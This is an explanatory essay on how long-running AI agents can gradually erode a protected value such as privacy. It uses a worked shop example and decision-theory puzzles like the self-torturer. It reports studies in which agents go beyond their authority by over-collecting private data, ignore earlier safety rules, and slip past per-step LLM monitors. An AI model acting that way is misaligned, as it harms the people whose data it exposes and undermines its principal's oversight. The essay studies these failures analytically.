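# Cumulative drift in long-running AI agents: how individually reasonable decisions can erode a protected value

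## The question, with a worked example

Cumulative drift is the gradual loss of something an AI agent ought to preserve, such as the privacy of the people it deals with, through a long series of decisions that each look acceptable. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal, using tools such as files, email or code. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a surrounding program turns the model's output into actions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for the goods.

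An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the manufacturer. A step is one decision by the agent and the resulting action. A run, or trajectory, is the whole ordered sequence of steps and their results. A protected value is something the principal wants to keep intact while the agent pursues its task, such as privacy, a safety margin or the honesty of the agent's reports. A step-level check tests one step in isolation from the rest of the run, as when the manager in Prakash's example approves a price. A run-level check would cover the accumulated record, such as everything the agent had bought since January.

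The difference between the two kinds of check matters more the longer agents work. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a resurgence of agents that carry information from one session to the next and act without direct supervision. Such an agent is idle most of the time. When an event arrives, it does some work, saves notes and becomes idle again, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a "run", but for cumulative drift the whole series of runs matters. Falling prices are one reason for the resurgence. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than the earlier Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads.

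Agents can also do harder work than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Thousands of small tradeoffs are like those maths problems, so an agent can make them without great ability if its job goes on long enough.

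### A shop with 10,000 customers

Suppose an agent runs customer service for a shop with 10,000 customers. The owner is the principal, the customers' privacy is the protected value, and the run lasts a year. When a customer writes in with a problem that a member of staff will have to finish, the agent can copy that customer's full record (address, orders, old complaints) into a log shared with the whole staff. This saves ten minutes because nobody has to look the customer up. Over the year the agent decides to do this 6,000 times, about sixteen times a day, each time for a customer who was not yet in the log.

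The owner would approve any one of these copies. Each saves ten minutes and lets a few colleagues see one customer's details, some of which they would have seen anyway. Over a year, the copies would save 1,000 hours of staff time but create a second, loosely guarded copy of the records of six customers in ten. If she were offered all of this as a package, she would refuse. She knows the time saved is roughly half a full-time job, but she thinks a log of that size is worth stealing and would be very hard to explain to her customers.

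Whether her two answers are consistent depends on how the harm grows with the number of records. The example is awkward because no single step stands out as the bad one. The 6,000th copy exposes one customer and saves ten minutes, just as the first did, and nobody asked the owner about the total at any point in the year.

### Three meanings of "reasonable"

It is tempting to say that the agent acted reasonably each time. That can mean that the rules allowed the step. It can mean that the step scored best, among the options open at that moment, by the agent's objective (the quantity it is trying to increase). Or it can mean that a reviewer who saw only that step would have approved it. People slide between these meanings, and they come apart quite easily. Take an objective that counts only saved staff time and satisfied customers:

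| Decision in the shop | Do the rules allow it? | Does it score best? | Would a reviewer who sees only this step approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one more record into the shared log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy nothing and let staff look the customer up | Yes | No, it costs ten minutes | Yes |
| Send a record to a courier to trace a parcel, against the privacy policy | No | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer does not know the policy |
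| Refund a large order at once, within the agent's spending limit, after a string of faulty deliveries | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not: the reviewer sees a large refund and none of the history |

The copy passes all three tests. It would still score best if the objective included a small penalty for each exposed record, as long as that penalty was less than the value of ten minutes.

It is well documented that agents take steps that serve the task but break the rules. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 test tasks, each with a way to do the job within the agent's authority and a tempting shortcut outside it. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. The most capable of the 13 models they tested, Claude Sonnet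 4.6 and several from the Qwen family, overstepped at least once in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data early on. The tasks rarely required this. For about 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one observed run finished the job while staying within the agent's authority. These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to tempt the agent to overstep.

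Cao and colleagues caught the violations by comparing each action with a list of forbidden ones. A step-level check is enough for that, provided somebody has written the list. The same method would find nothing in the shop, because no such list includes copying a record.

A reviewer can also approve a step that the rules forbid. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies agents that follow a safety rule when it appears in the most recent part of their context, but break it on a matched task when they would have to retrieve it from earlier in the history. No attacker is involved. A reviewer who saw only the latest action, and not the old instruction, might well approve it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes "constraint drift", a related failure in teams of agents. The team starts with explicit rules, such as which files it may edit, but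 the rules lose their practical force as the agents delegate and coordinate. In both cases somebody had stated a rule that would have prevented the harm, whereas the shop's owner never did.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives some idea of how much a reviewer misses by seeing one step at a time. It describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file, and sends the summary through an external email service with the raw data still in it. Dhodapkar and Pishori had an LLM judge 72 recorded runs one action at a time, with no memory of earlier actions. It flagged 20 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation and 13 of the 34 safe ones. When it could see the three most recent actions, it flagged only 22 of the violating runs, and 16 of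 the safe ones. The runs were labelled roughly, mostly by which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was, so an email that the agent had properly cleaned could still count as a leak. Even so, a judge that misses nearly half the violations and flags more than a third of the safe runs is a weak safeguard.

In that example, different kinds of steps combine to cause the leak, and sending the email completes it. A reviewer who knew what was in the working file could stop the email. The shop has no equivalent step. Even a reviewer who had read the entire log would find that the next copy adds one record to the 5,999 already there and saves ten minutes.

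### What counts as cumulative drift

Cumulative drift is the loss of a protected value through steps that each pass a reasonable test, when the principal would reject the loss as a whole. Dhodapkar and Pishori define "safety drift" in almost the same way, as a sequence of actions that each appear safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety property. They test the sequence against a fixed property, whereas cumulative drift depends on whether the principal would accept the loss. If the shop's owner looked at the full log and decided that 1,000 hours were worth it, there would be no drift, even if some of her customers disliked her decision.

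The definition uses the phrase "a reasonable test", so anyone claiming cumulative drift has to specify the test. If the steps pass only because a reviewer saw too little, the claim is modest, and a better-informed reviewer may be enough to fix the problem. A much stronger claim is that every step was best by an objective that already gave privacy its proper weight, and it is far from obvious that this can happen at all.

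The pattern also appears outside privacy and office work. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), which covers machines such as self-driving cars, warns that locally acceptable decisions can add up to an unsafe outcome. One of its examples is a slightly aggressive merge that hits nobody but sets off a chain of braking further back. Another is a car that cautiously keeps waiting until traffic deadlocks. The waiting car is more like the shop example because the problem comes from repeating a harmless choice, whereas the merge is a single choice with a delayed effect.

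Several other things go wrong in long runs and are easy to confuse with this.

Cumulative drift differs from accumulated mistakes because it can happen without any error. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists compounding errors and goal drift first among the challenges of long agent tasks. If the shop's agent misread an address in January and sent parcels to the wrong house until December, the damage would also build up step by step, but a competent reviewer who had the right address would fault the very first parcel.

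Goal drift is an agent's departure, over a run, from the objective or rule it was given. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to biases that build up in an agent's memory, and illustrates a related problem with a user's mild preference that grows stronger each time the agent rewrites its summary. Researchers have measured goal drift in tests, and the shop's agent could pass every one of them because its objective is the same in December as it was in January. This constancy contributes to the problem, since an agent that stopped trying to save staff time would have copied fewer records.

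An agent with a hidden aim of exposing the customer database could make the same 6,000 copies in the same order, and no one could tell from the log alone whether the cause was deliberate sabotage or cumulative drift. Drift requires no hidden aim, so evidence that an agent is honest and well-meaning does not rule it out.

Finally, developers may change the model itself. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe an "alignment drift hypothesis", in which an AI system that starts out aligned (roughly, behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current LLM agents, and their small retraining experiment gave mixed results. Cumulative drift does not depend on this hypothesis, because it can happen even if the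 shop's model stays the same all year.

### Kahn's railway

The worry is much older than AI agents. *The tyranny of small decisions*, by the economist Alfred Kahn (1966), uses the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to a retelling on the website Futility Closet, *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

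Kahn generalized the point. Suppose a hundred consumers each choose some small option x, and the market responds with a large outcome X, equal to a hundred times x. The same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X if asked directly. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose. Each traveller decided how to get to Ithaca that day without deciding whether Ithaca should have a train.

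Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the argument to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as hundreds of small tracts were converted, though nobody planned the overall loss. In the Florida Everglades, the small decisions were to add one more drainage canal, one more road, one more retirement village. In such cases, Odum writes, "the central question is never addressed directly".

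Both arguments depend on a guess about what people would have said. Odum thinks the public would "probably" have chosen to keep the marshes, but offers no survey. The dismay of Ithaca's commuters is better evidence, though people can be sorry to lose a train without being willing to pay to keep it. Still, ticket sales plausibly understated what the line was worth to them, because a ticket paid for one journey and nobody was paying for the assurance that a train would be there when snow closed the road. Similarly, the ten minutes are a factor in every decision in the shop, but the size of the log never is.

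The shop differs from the Ithaca line and the marshes because one agent makes all 6,000 decisions, for one owner. No single traveller could have saved the line by taking the train more often, and no single landowner could have saved the marshes. The shop's agent controls the total and could check it at any time by counting the entries in its own log.

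## When good steps must add up to a good result

Since one agent makes every decision in the shop for one owner, there is a short argument that its decisions cannot go wrong together. Suppose the owner could give every possible state of her shop a score, V, that reflects everything she cares about. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including how much staff time the agent has saved and whose records are in the log. Suppose also that every step the agent takes raises V. The change over the year is the sum of the changes at each step:

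V(end) − V(start) = [V(after step 1) − V(start)] + [V(after step 2) − V(after step 1)] + … + [V(end) − V(before the last step)]

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the score goes from 100 to 103, then 104, then 109, the gains are 3, 1 and 5, which add up to the total rise of 9. If every gain is positive, the total is positive too, no matter how many steps there are or how small they are.

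If the assumptions hold, steps that each improve matters by the owner's standards cannot leave her worse off than when she started, so the strong form of cumulative drift is impossible. She could still miss the best available result, because the guarantee is only relative to her starting point.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting numerical rewards, rely on the same cancellation. Designers often add small rewards for steps that look like progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward each time it touches the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. The standard remedy, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999, is to choose one fixed function of the state and base the added rewards only on changes in its value, so that losing the ball subtracts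 as much reward as regaining it adds. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the telescoping sum to show that no strategy can then raise its total by cycling through the same states.

The remedy fails if the designer counts the gains and ignores the losses. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares of a grid, turning round each time. If only gains count, the agent can collect up to 0.118 points per loop. Looping forever would earn it about 2.0 points in all, a finite total because later rewards count for slightly less. When losses are included, the changes around each loop sum to zero. A shop makes the same mistake if it records the minutes saved by each copy but not the exposure.

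### Uncertain outcomes

The argument also works when the agent cannot be sure what its steps will do, if we replace V with expected V, the average of V over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If every step raises expected V from whatever state the agent has actually reached, then the whole run has a higher expected V than staying in the starting state, though individual runs can still end with a lower V than they started with.

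In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred tosses. Such a person should decline the last toss whatever happened in the first 99. That makes the 99th toss the last one, so he should decline that too, and so on back to the first.

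For someone who values every dollar equally, each toss is worth $50 on average and a hundred are worth $5,000. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson puts the chance of losing money over the hundred tosses at about 1 in 2,300. If that person does lose money, they were unlucky but made no mistake. So a bad result from a single run of the shop's agent is not, by itself, evidence that any of its steps was bad.

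Samuelson's condition about levels of wealth matters because a decision about one bet at the start does not settle whether to take later ones. He warned in a footnote that somebody who refuses one toss today might sensibly accept a long series if winning early would make him rich enough to welcome the later tosses.

Stefánsson raises a different objection, to a principle the proof needs to get from single bets to the whole package. Under this principle, called Event-Wise Dominance, you must prefer the package without an extra bet if you would rather do without that bet however the earlier ones turn out. People who care about the spread of possible results, and not only their average, have reason to reject this. For the shop, the argument therefore assumes that the owner judges a risky year by its average result, which she may not do, especially if one possible result is ruin.

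### A ranking without gaps that stays the same

Giving every state a number assumes that the owner can compare any two states and that her preferences aren't circular. No function V can represent circular preferences, so an agent that follows them step by step can end up in a state she hates.

An agent that cannot rank some of its options faces a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) imagines Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She still could not rank them if the holiday were a day longer, so the two are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The entry also discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham can then defend both setting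 out for the mountain and turning back at its foot. But turning back there is worse than never having left home, because by then Isaac has reason not to trust his father.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson reduces the problem to two trades. You swap A for B, which you cannot rank against A, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, which you cannot rank against B either. Neither trade is for something worse, but together they leave you with a worse version of what you started with.

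A series of acceptable steps can leave the owner with a worse result only when the test for each step is "not worse". If every step must be a definite improvement, and her preferences are not circular, the end is better than the start even if she cannot rank every pair of states. Instructing an agent to avoid making things worse is therefore looser than it sounds, because it allows a decline that would be ruled out by an instruction to act only when a step clearly helps.

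The ranking must also stay the same throughout the run. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) describes a game show with a skiing holiday in box A and a beach holiday in box B. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Then you change your mind and take box A, without the voucher. Putting the voucher in box B made sense as long as you thought you probably wouldn't change your mind, and taking box A made sense once you wanted to ski. But you could have had both the skiing and the $50 if you had put the voucher in box A. The same could happen in the shop if a new manager arrived in June with different priorities. Each step could be right by the priorities at the time, while the year as a whole is poor by both the old priorities and the new ones. Measuring each new loss from the level left by the previous one can do similar damage even if nobody's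 priorities change.

### Stale prices

To see whether the owner can consistently approve any single copy but refuse all 6,000, suppose the total harm from having k customers' records in the log is equivalent to 0.002k² minutes of staff time. The numbers are invented, but the shape is plausible. A thief would get more records from a longer log, so if a longer log is also more tempting to steal, and the chance of theft rises in proportion to its length, then expected harm rises with the square of the length.

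Each copy saves ten minutes. The first adds 0.002 minutes of harm, about an eighth of a second. Each later copy adds more harm than the first, by roughly 0.004 minutes for every record already in the log.

| Records in the log | Harm added by the latest copy (minutes) | Total time saved (minutes) | Total harm (minutes) | Net benefit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.002 | 9.998 |
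| 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 60,000 | 72,000 | −12,000 |

The net benefit peaks at 2,500 records, where one more copy does as much harm as it saves in time. After that, each copy does more harm than good, though the total savings still exceed the total harm until the shop reaches 5,000 records. By the end of the year, the copies have saved 1,000 hours and done 1,200 hours' worth of harm.

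A judge who keeps using the first step's estimate of 0.002 minutes per copy approves all 6,000 copies, because they seem to add only 12 minutes in total. They actually add 72,000. The estimate was accurate when the judge first used it, and nothing about any individual customer has changed since, but each new copy adds more time because the log has grown. A reviewer who has read the whole log can make the same mistake if she knows it has 5,999 entries but not that the next one will add 24 minutes.

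The telescoping argument requires each step's gain to be measured from the state in which the agent takes that step. It fails here because the stale price measures every gain from the empty log on 1 January. With correct prices, copy 2,501 is the first step that lowers V.

So the owner is consistent, provided that by approving "any one copy" she means any one copy added to a short log. If each record caused a flat 12 minutes of harm, the total would still be 72,000 minutes, but she should have refused the first copy.

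*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which deciding piece by piece is safe. You are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers look better than your other trousers whatever shoes and shirt you wear with them. You can then choose the green trousers without thinking about the rest. An agent can't decide whether to copy a record in the same way, because whether the copy is worth making depends on how many other records it copies. The choice looks separate because the ten minutes are always available.

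Keeping the estimate of harm per copy up to date need not take much work. Suppose the agent makes 1,500 copies a quarter and the owner re-estimates the harm from one more copy only at the start of each quarter. Her estimate is almost nothing in January, about six minutes in April and about twelve in July, so she stops the copying in July with 3,000 records in the log. The net benefit is then 12,000 minutes, only 500 short of the best possible. She does need to know roughly how harm grows with the number of copies, which is harder than counting entries.

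### Costs left out of the score

An agent can also assign the right value to everything it considers and still leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one thing eventually takes something away from another.

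Their worked example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer gives the system an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises, its score on that objective keeps climbing, while the sum the designer values rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four the designer includes.

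Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising an incomplete objective settles into a stable state, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. They add that this is a disaster only if that level is bad enough. A bad enough lowest level is also one of the conditions for their stronger result, that such optimisation eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

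The telescoping sum is valid in this model, but it adds up the machine's score, not the designer's. As in the shop, the early steps really are good, which makes it easy to trust the objective for too long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study one remedy, in which the designer revises the objective at regular intervals based on the current state. In their model, this makes her better off even under pessimistic assumptions about how the machine behaves between revisions.

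Harm can also go uncounted if a "state" leaves out the past. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a chess player may care about how a game went as well as winning it. Likewise, if a thief copies the log in March and the agent deletes it in December, the shop's files look the same as they did in January, but the customers have lost their privacy. V therefore has to score past events as well as the present situation.

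### Finitely many steps

The last assumption is that the run has finitely many steps. Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999) shows how badly things can go without it. An agent with no money receives a series of offers from an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On the nth offer she can take one bill from the top, or she can take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and hand back the lowest-numbered bill she holds, which she can never recover. The second option looks far better. It nets $3 on the first offer, $7 on the second and $15 on the third, so after three offers she has $25 instead of the $3 she would have from taking single bills.

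Infinitely many offers fit into one minute if they come at half a minute, three-quarters of a minute, seven-eighths of a minute and so on. In that case, the agent who always takes the larger amount gives up bill 1 in the first exchange, bill 2 in the second and so on. She gives up each bill at some point before the minute ends, so she finishes with nothing. The agent who takes one bill at a time finishes with infinitely many.

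Every step made the first agent richer. The telescoping sum gives her wealth after any finite number of exchanges, but her position at the end of the minute is not her position after any particular exchange. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of jump "discontinuity at infinity".

García Fronti (2008), in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, reports Machina's objection that the story's rules do not determine how things stand when the minute is up. Barrett and Arntzenius reply that anyone can trace each bill separately to where it ends up. Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, argues that the minute's work cannot be finished, because tasks done one at a time must go from one remaining to none, and an infinite series never has just one remaining. On this view, the agent was right to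 take the larger amount every time.

The dispute does not matter for AI agents, because no agent has taken infinitely many steps. Even an agent with no scheduled end has taken a finite number whenever its owner checks on it. If the owner finds that things have got worse, one of the other assumptions must be false.

### A rising score and no privacy left

Even when all the assumptions hold, the argument applies only to V as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular thing V counts will be preserved. Suppose the agent's objective gives ten points for each customer record copied into the log, because the copy saves minutes, and six points for each customer whose record is still outside it. At the start nobody is in the log, and the 10,000 customers contribute 60,000 points. Each copy adds ten points and removes six, so V rises by four. The agent weighs privacy correctly at every step,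 but when it has copied everyone, V stands at 100,000 and no customer has any privacy left.

One response is that nothing went wrong. If the owner truly values a customer's privacy at six minutes of staff time, she gave up privacy worth 60,000 minutes and saved 100,000. She might not like to see the trade written down, but she would not reject the loss, so by definition there was no drift.

The other response is that she would be horrified, and that the objective was therefore wrong from the beginning. This could happen if somebody asked her how much harm one exposed record would do, she gave a cautious answer, and the designer used it for every record. On the curve from the table, exposing all 10,000 customers does 200,000 minutes of harm and leaves her 100,000 minutes worse off, while the agent's score rises by 40,000. Because the objective itself contains the outdated estimate, recalculating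 the score before every step will never reveal the error.

The second response is more convincing when the owner would refuse the total change, because a score that ranks the final state above the first is then not her score. Recent theoretical work also suggests that including every value in an objective offers little protection. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an objective can respond to everything people care about and still lead to catastrophe when a powerful agent optimises it. In a simpler model from the paper, an agent controls two railway switches. Its scores match the human ones for three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. These results show that such objectives can pass a test of similarity to human values, but not how often training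 would produce one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary way to get the objective wrong. If an objective gives even a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage, an agent can sometimes get the best average score by staying there and never going on to the real goal. Saved staff time is such a stage, since the owner presumably wants to use that time for something else.

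Some philosophers would look for the fault in a particular step. Gustafsson defends the principle that if someone with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices was irrational. He argues that people choose at particular moments, so a rule that condemned only the series could never help them decide when to stop. Arntzenius and his co-authors likewise hold that a person whose every choice is rational is "beyond rational reproach".

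Doody illustrates the opposing intuition with an example in which you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. Together the trades look foolish, though it is hard to say which rule either one broke. Doody takes no side on whether separate rules apply to whole series of choices, but suggests that such behaviour seems irrational to us partly because we want to be able to tell flattering stories about ourselves.

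Gustafsson's approach works well for the shop with the rising harm curve, because anyone who knows the curve can find the first bad step. But his principle applies only to agents whose beliefs are rational. An agent that still believes a copy adds an eighth of a second may be choosing sensibly given that belief. Its mistake is to keep believing it as the log grows. By the owner's standards, the last 3,500 of the 6,000 copies were bad steps, and a reviewer with an up-to-date estimate of the harm would have refused them all.

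## The self-torturer puzzle: preferring every step and rejecting the outcome

Anyone who knew how harm grows with the length of the shop's log could name copy 2,501 as the first bad one. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a case where even a fully informed person seems unable to name a bad step.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or advances by one setting for $10,000. He can never go back. Settings that are far apart do feel different, and if he keeps advancing, he will eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his whole fortune, which would be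 $10 million at setting 1,000, to return to 0.

The pain at the top setting need not be extreme at any one moment. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that it is constant and that the self-torturer has to live with it for the rest of his life. Quinn writes in the 1994 reprint of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* that most of us are in a similar position, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

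### How the preferences form a circle

The trouble comes from six claims that all look reasonable:

1. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him.
2. The higher of the two pays $10,000 more.
3. He cares only about pain and money.
4. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, up to 1,000 over 999.
5. He prefers 0 to 1,000.
6. Each week, he ought to take whichever of his two options he prefers.

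By claims 4 and 6, he goes all the way to 1,000, which by claim 5 is worse than never having started. The telescoping argument cannot rule out this outcome, because claims 4 and 5 make his preferences circular. No score could match them, since it would have to rise at each of the thousand steps and still end lower than it began.

He has no best place to stop either. At every setting below 1,000 he would prefer the next one, and at 1,000 he would prefer to be at 0. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose the man ought to advance whenever he prefers the next setting, and always does what he ought. Then he ought to make the first advance, because he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, but he also ought not to make it, because it will lead to 999 more and leave him at a setting he likes less than 0.

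Duncan MacIntosh accepts that a man whose preferences really are circular "rationally should proceed to the maximum level", as Andreou (2015) reports in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the man would never pick 1,000 if asked to choose one setting from the whole dial. He has preferences about the whole range that don't show up in his choices between neighbouring settings.

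Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer. Each week he has forgotten the earlier ones, blames his pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He too ends up in agony, though each choice seems sensible given what he knows. A reviewer who sees only one step of an agent's run is in much the same position.

They conclude that a good solution must let a person accept any one of these offers on its own but require him to stop at some point in a series of them. They call this condition Non-Segmentation. White separates the two questions that remain. The first is what mistake the man makes if he accepts every offer, and the second is why he may ever refuse $10,000 to avoid something he cannot feel.

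### Is every step really harmless?

The most direct answer is that some steps do more harm than they seem to. Suppose the man's pain at each setting could be measured in dollars. If all 1,000 steps together do more than $10 million of harm, they average more than $10,000 each, so at least one step harms him by more than the $10,000 he receives for taking it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a method, proposed by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, for detecting differences in pain that the man cannot feel directly. He tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Because the top and bottom settings clearly differ, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That is evidence that the second hurts a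 little more, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and that using different words on other occasions doesn't make him feel a difference today. They also find it hard to believe that, as this view implies, he should refuse the $10,000 at some particular step even if it were the only step he was ever offered. This is easier to believe of someone who is already in serious pain and would have to live with a little more of it for decades.

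Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* compares the case to the sorites, the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves only five, which are not a heap. On most accounts, the removal of some particular grain does stop it being a heap, but which grain is either unknowable or unsettled.

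Elson thinks the same is true of the dial. In a simplified model that sets imperceptibility aside, each advance adds five points' worth of money, and the total harm from the pain grows by about a third each time. The man is best off at setting 10, and by setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. Real people have no such exact figures, so instead of a single best setting there is a range in which no setting is clearly better than another. The man should stop somewhere in that range.

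Elson admits that this does not settle Quinn's original version. Pain is bad only because of how it feels, so if the man cannot feel the increase, it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money. Many protected values can be harmed without anyone feeling it. A customer can lose privacy without noticing, for example, so the claim that every step is harmless is much weaker for privacy than for pain.

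### Keeping to a stopping point

Quinn leaves the man's preferences as they are. He thinks the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and keep to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he gets there. White quotes Quinn's condition that such a strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including the man's later preferences.

To choose a stopping point, the man can compare settings that are far enough apart to feel different. White describes a method that the philosopher Erik Carlson developed from a suggestion of Quinn's. Suppose the man lists every fiftieth setting and finds that he prefers 300 to every earlier setting on the list, but that 350 is definitely worse than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300. If a more closely spaced list also includes a setting that is definitely worse than an earlier one, he should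 use that list instead.

Portmore defends keeping to the plan. A man called Quintin has resolved to stop at 50, one of many acceptable settings. Portmore agrees that 51 would satisfy Quintin's preferences better, but denies that he ought to advance. Quintin could reach 51 by knocking the dial accidentally, but he cannot choose to do that. The only other way is to abandon his resolution because he wants another $10,000, which is the temptation he made it to resist. Portmore considers that a bad response to Quintin's reasons, and argues that nobody ought to do something they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. Quintin could reconsider if his circumstances or priorities had changed.

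Portmore even accepts that Quintin should take a pill that would make him advance, if he had one. So he objects to how Quintin gets to 51, not to 51 itself. That makes sense as a theory of what a person ought to do, but it is less satisfying for someone who has to decide how far a dial should go.

White objects to explaining the self-torturer's mistake as a broken plan, because a man who never makes a plan cannot break one. Suppose such a man assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, but failing to plan cannot be his whole mistake, because another man with no plan might stop in time. Portmore replies that a man is required to make a resolution only when going further without one risks overshooting. On this view, the man who went to 1,000 needed a resolution, even though the man who stopped in time never did.

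### Projects that no single act defeats

Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the self-torturer can go wrong without making any wrong choice. They give the example of someone writing a book who, at four o'clock one Sunday, is tempted to read one more newspaper article. Reading one article will not prevent the book from being finished, but someone who gives in every time will never finish it. They call writing the book a vague project because it has no exact point of success or failure and no particular moment of work is essential.

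Living a life relatively free of pain is also a vague project. It requires the man to stop turning the dial before he has ruined his life, and it permits him to refuse the money in any given week even though he would prefer to take it. He cannot refuse every offer, because his other project is to make a decent amount of money. He doesn't have to stop in any particular week, but if he never stops, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single advance was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

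Tenenbaum expanded this into a general theory in the book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), the subject of a symposium in Philosophical Inquiries (2023). The theory begins with actions that take time, such as writing a book, whereas many theories of rational choice begin with what a person prefers or intends at a given moment. In this theory, rational people take sufficient means to the ends they are pursuing, and give up at least one end when they realise that two cannot both succeed. Whether someone acted rationally over a year therefore does not depend only on whether they were rational at each moment of it.

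If Tenenbaum is right, the strong form of cumulative drift is possible, and Gustafsson's principle that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice is false. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) gives one of several reasons to doubt him. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, so less pain is always better. If so, each advance harms the man a little, and the question is again whether the money makes up for it.

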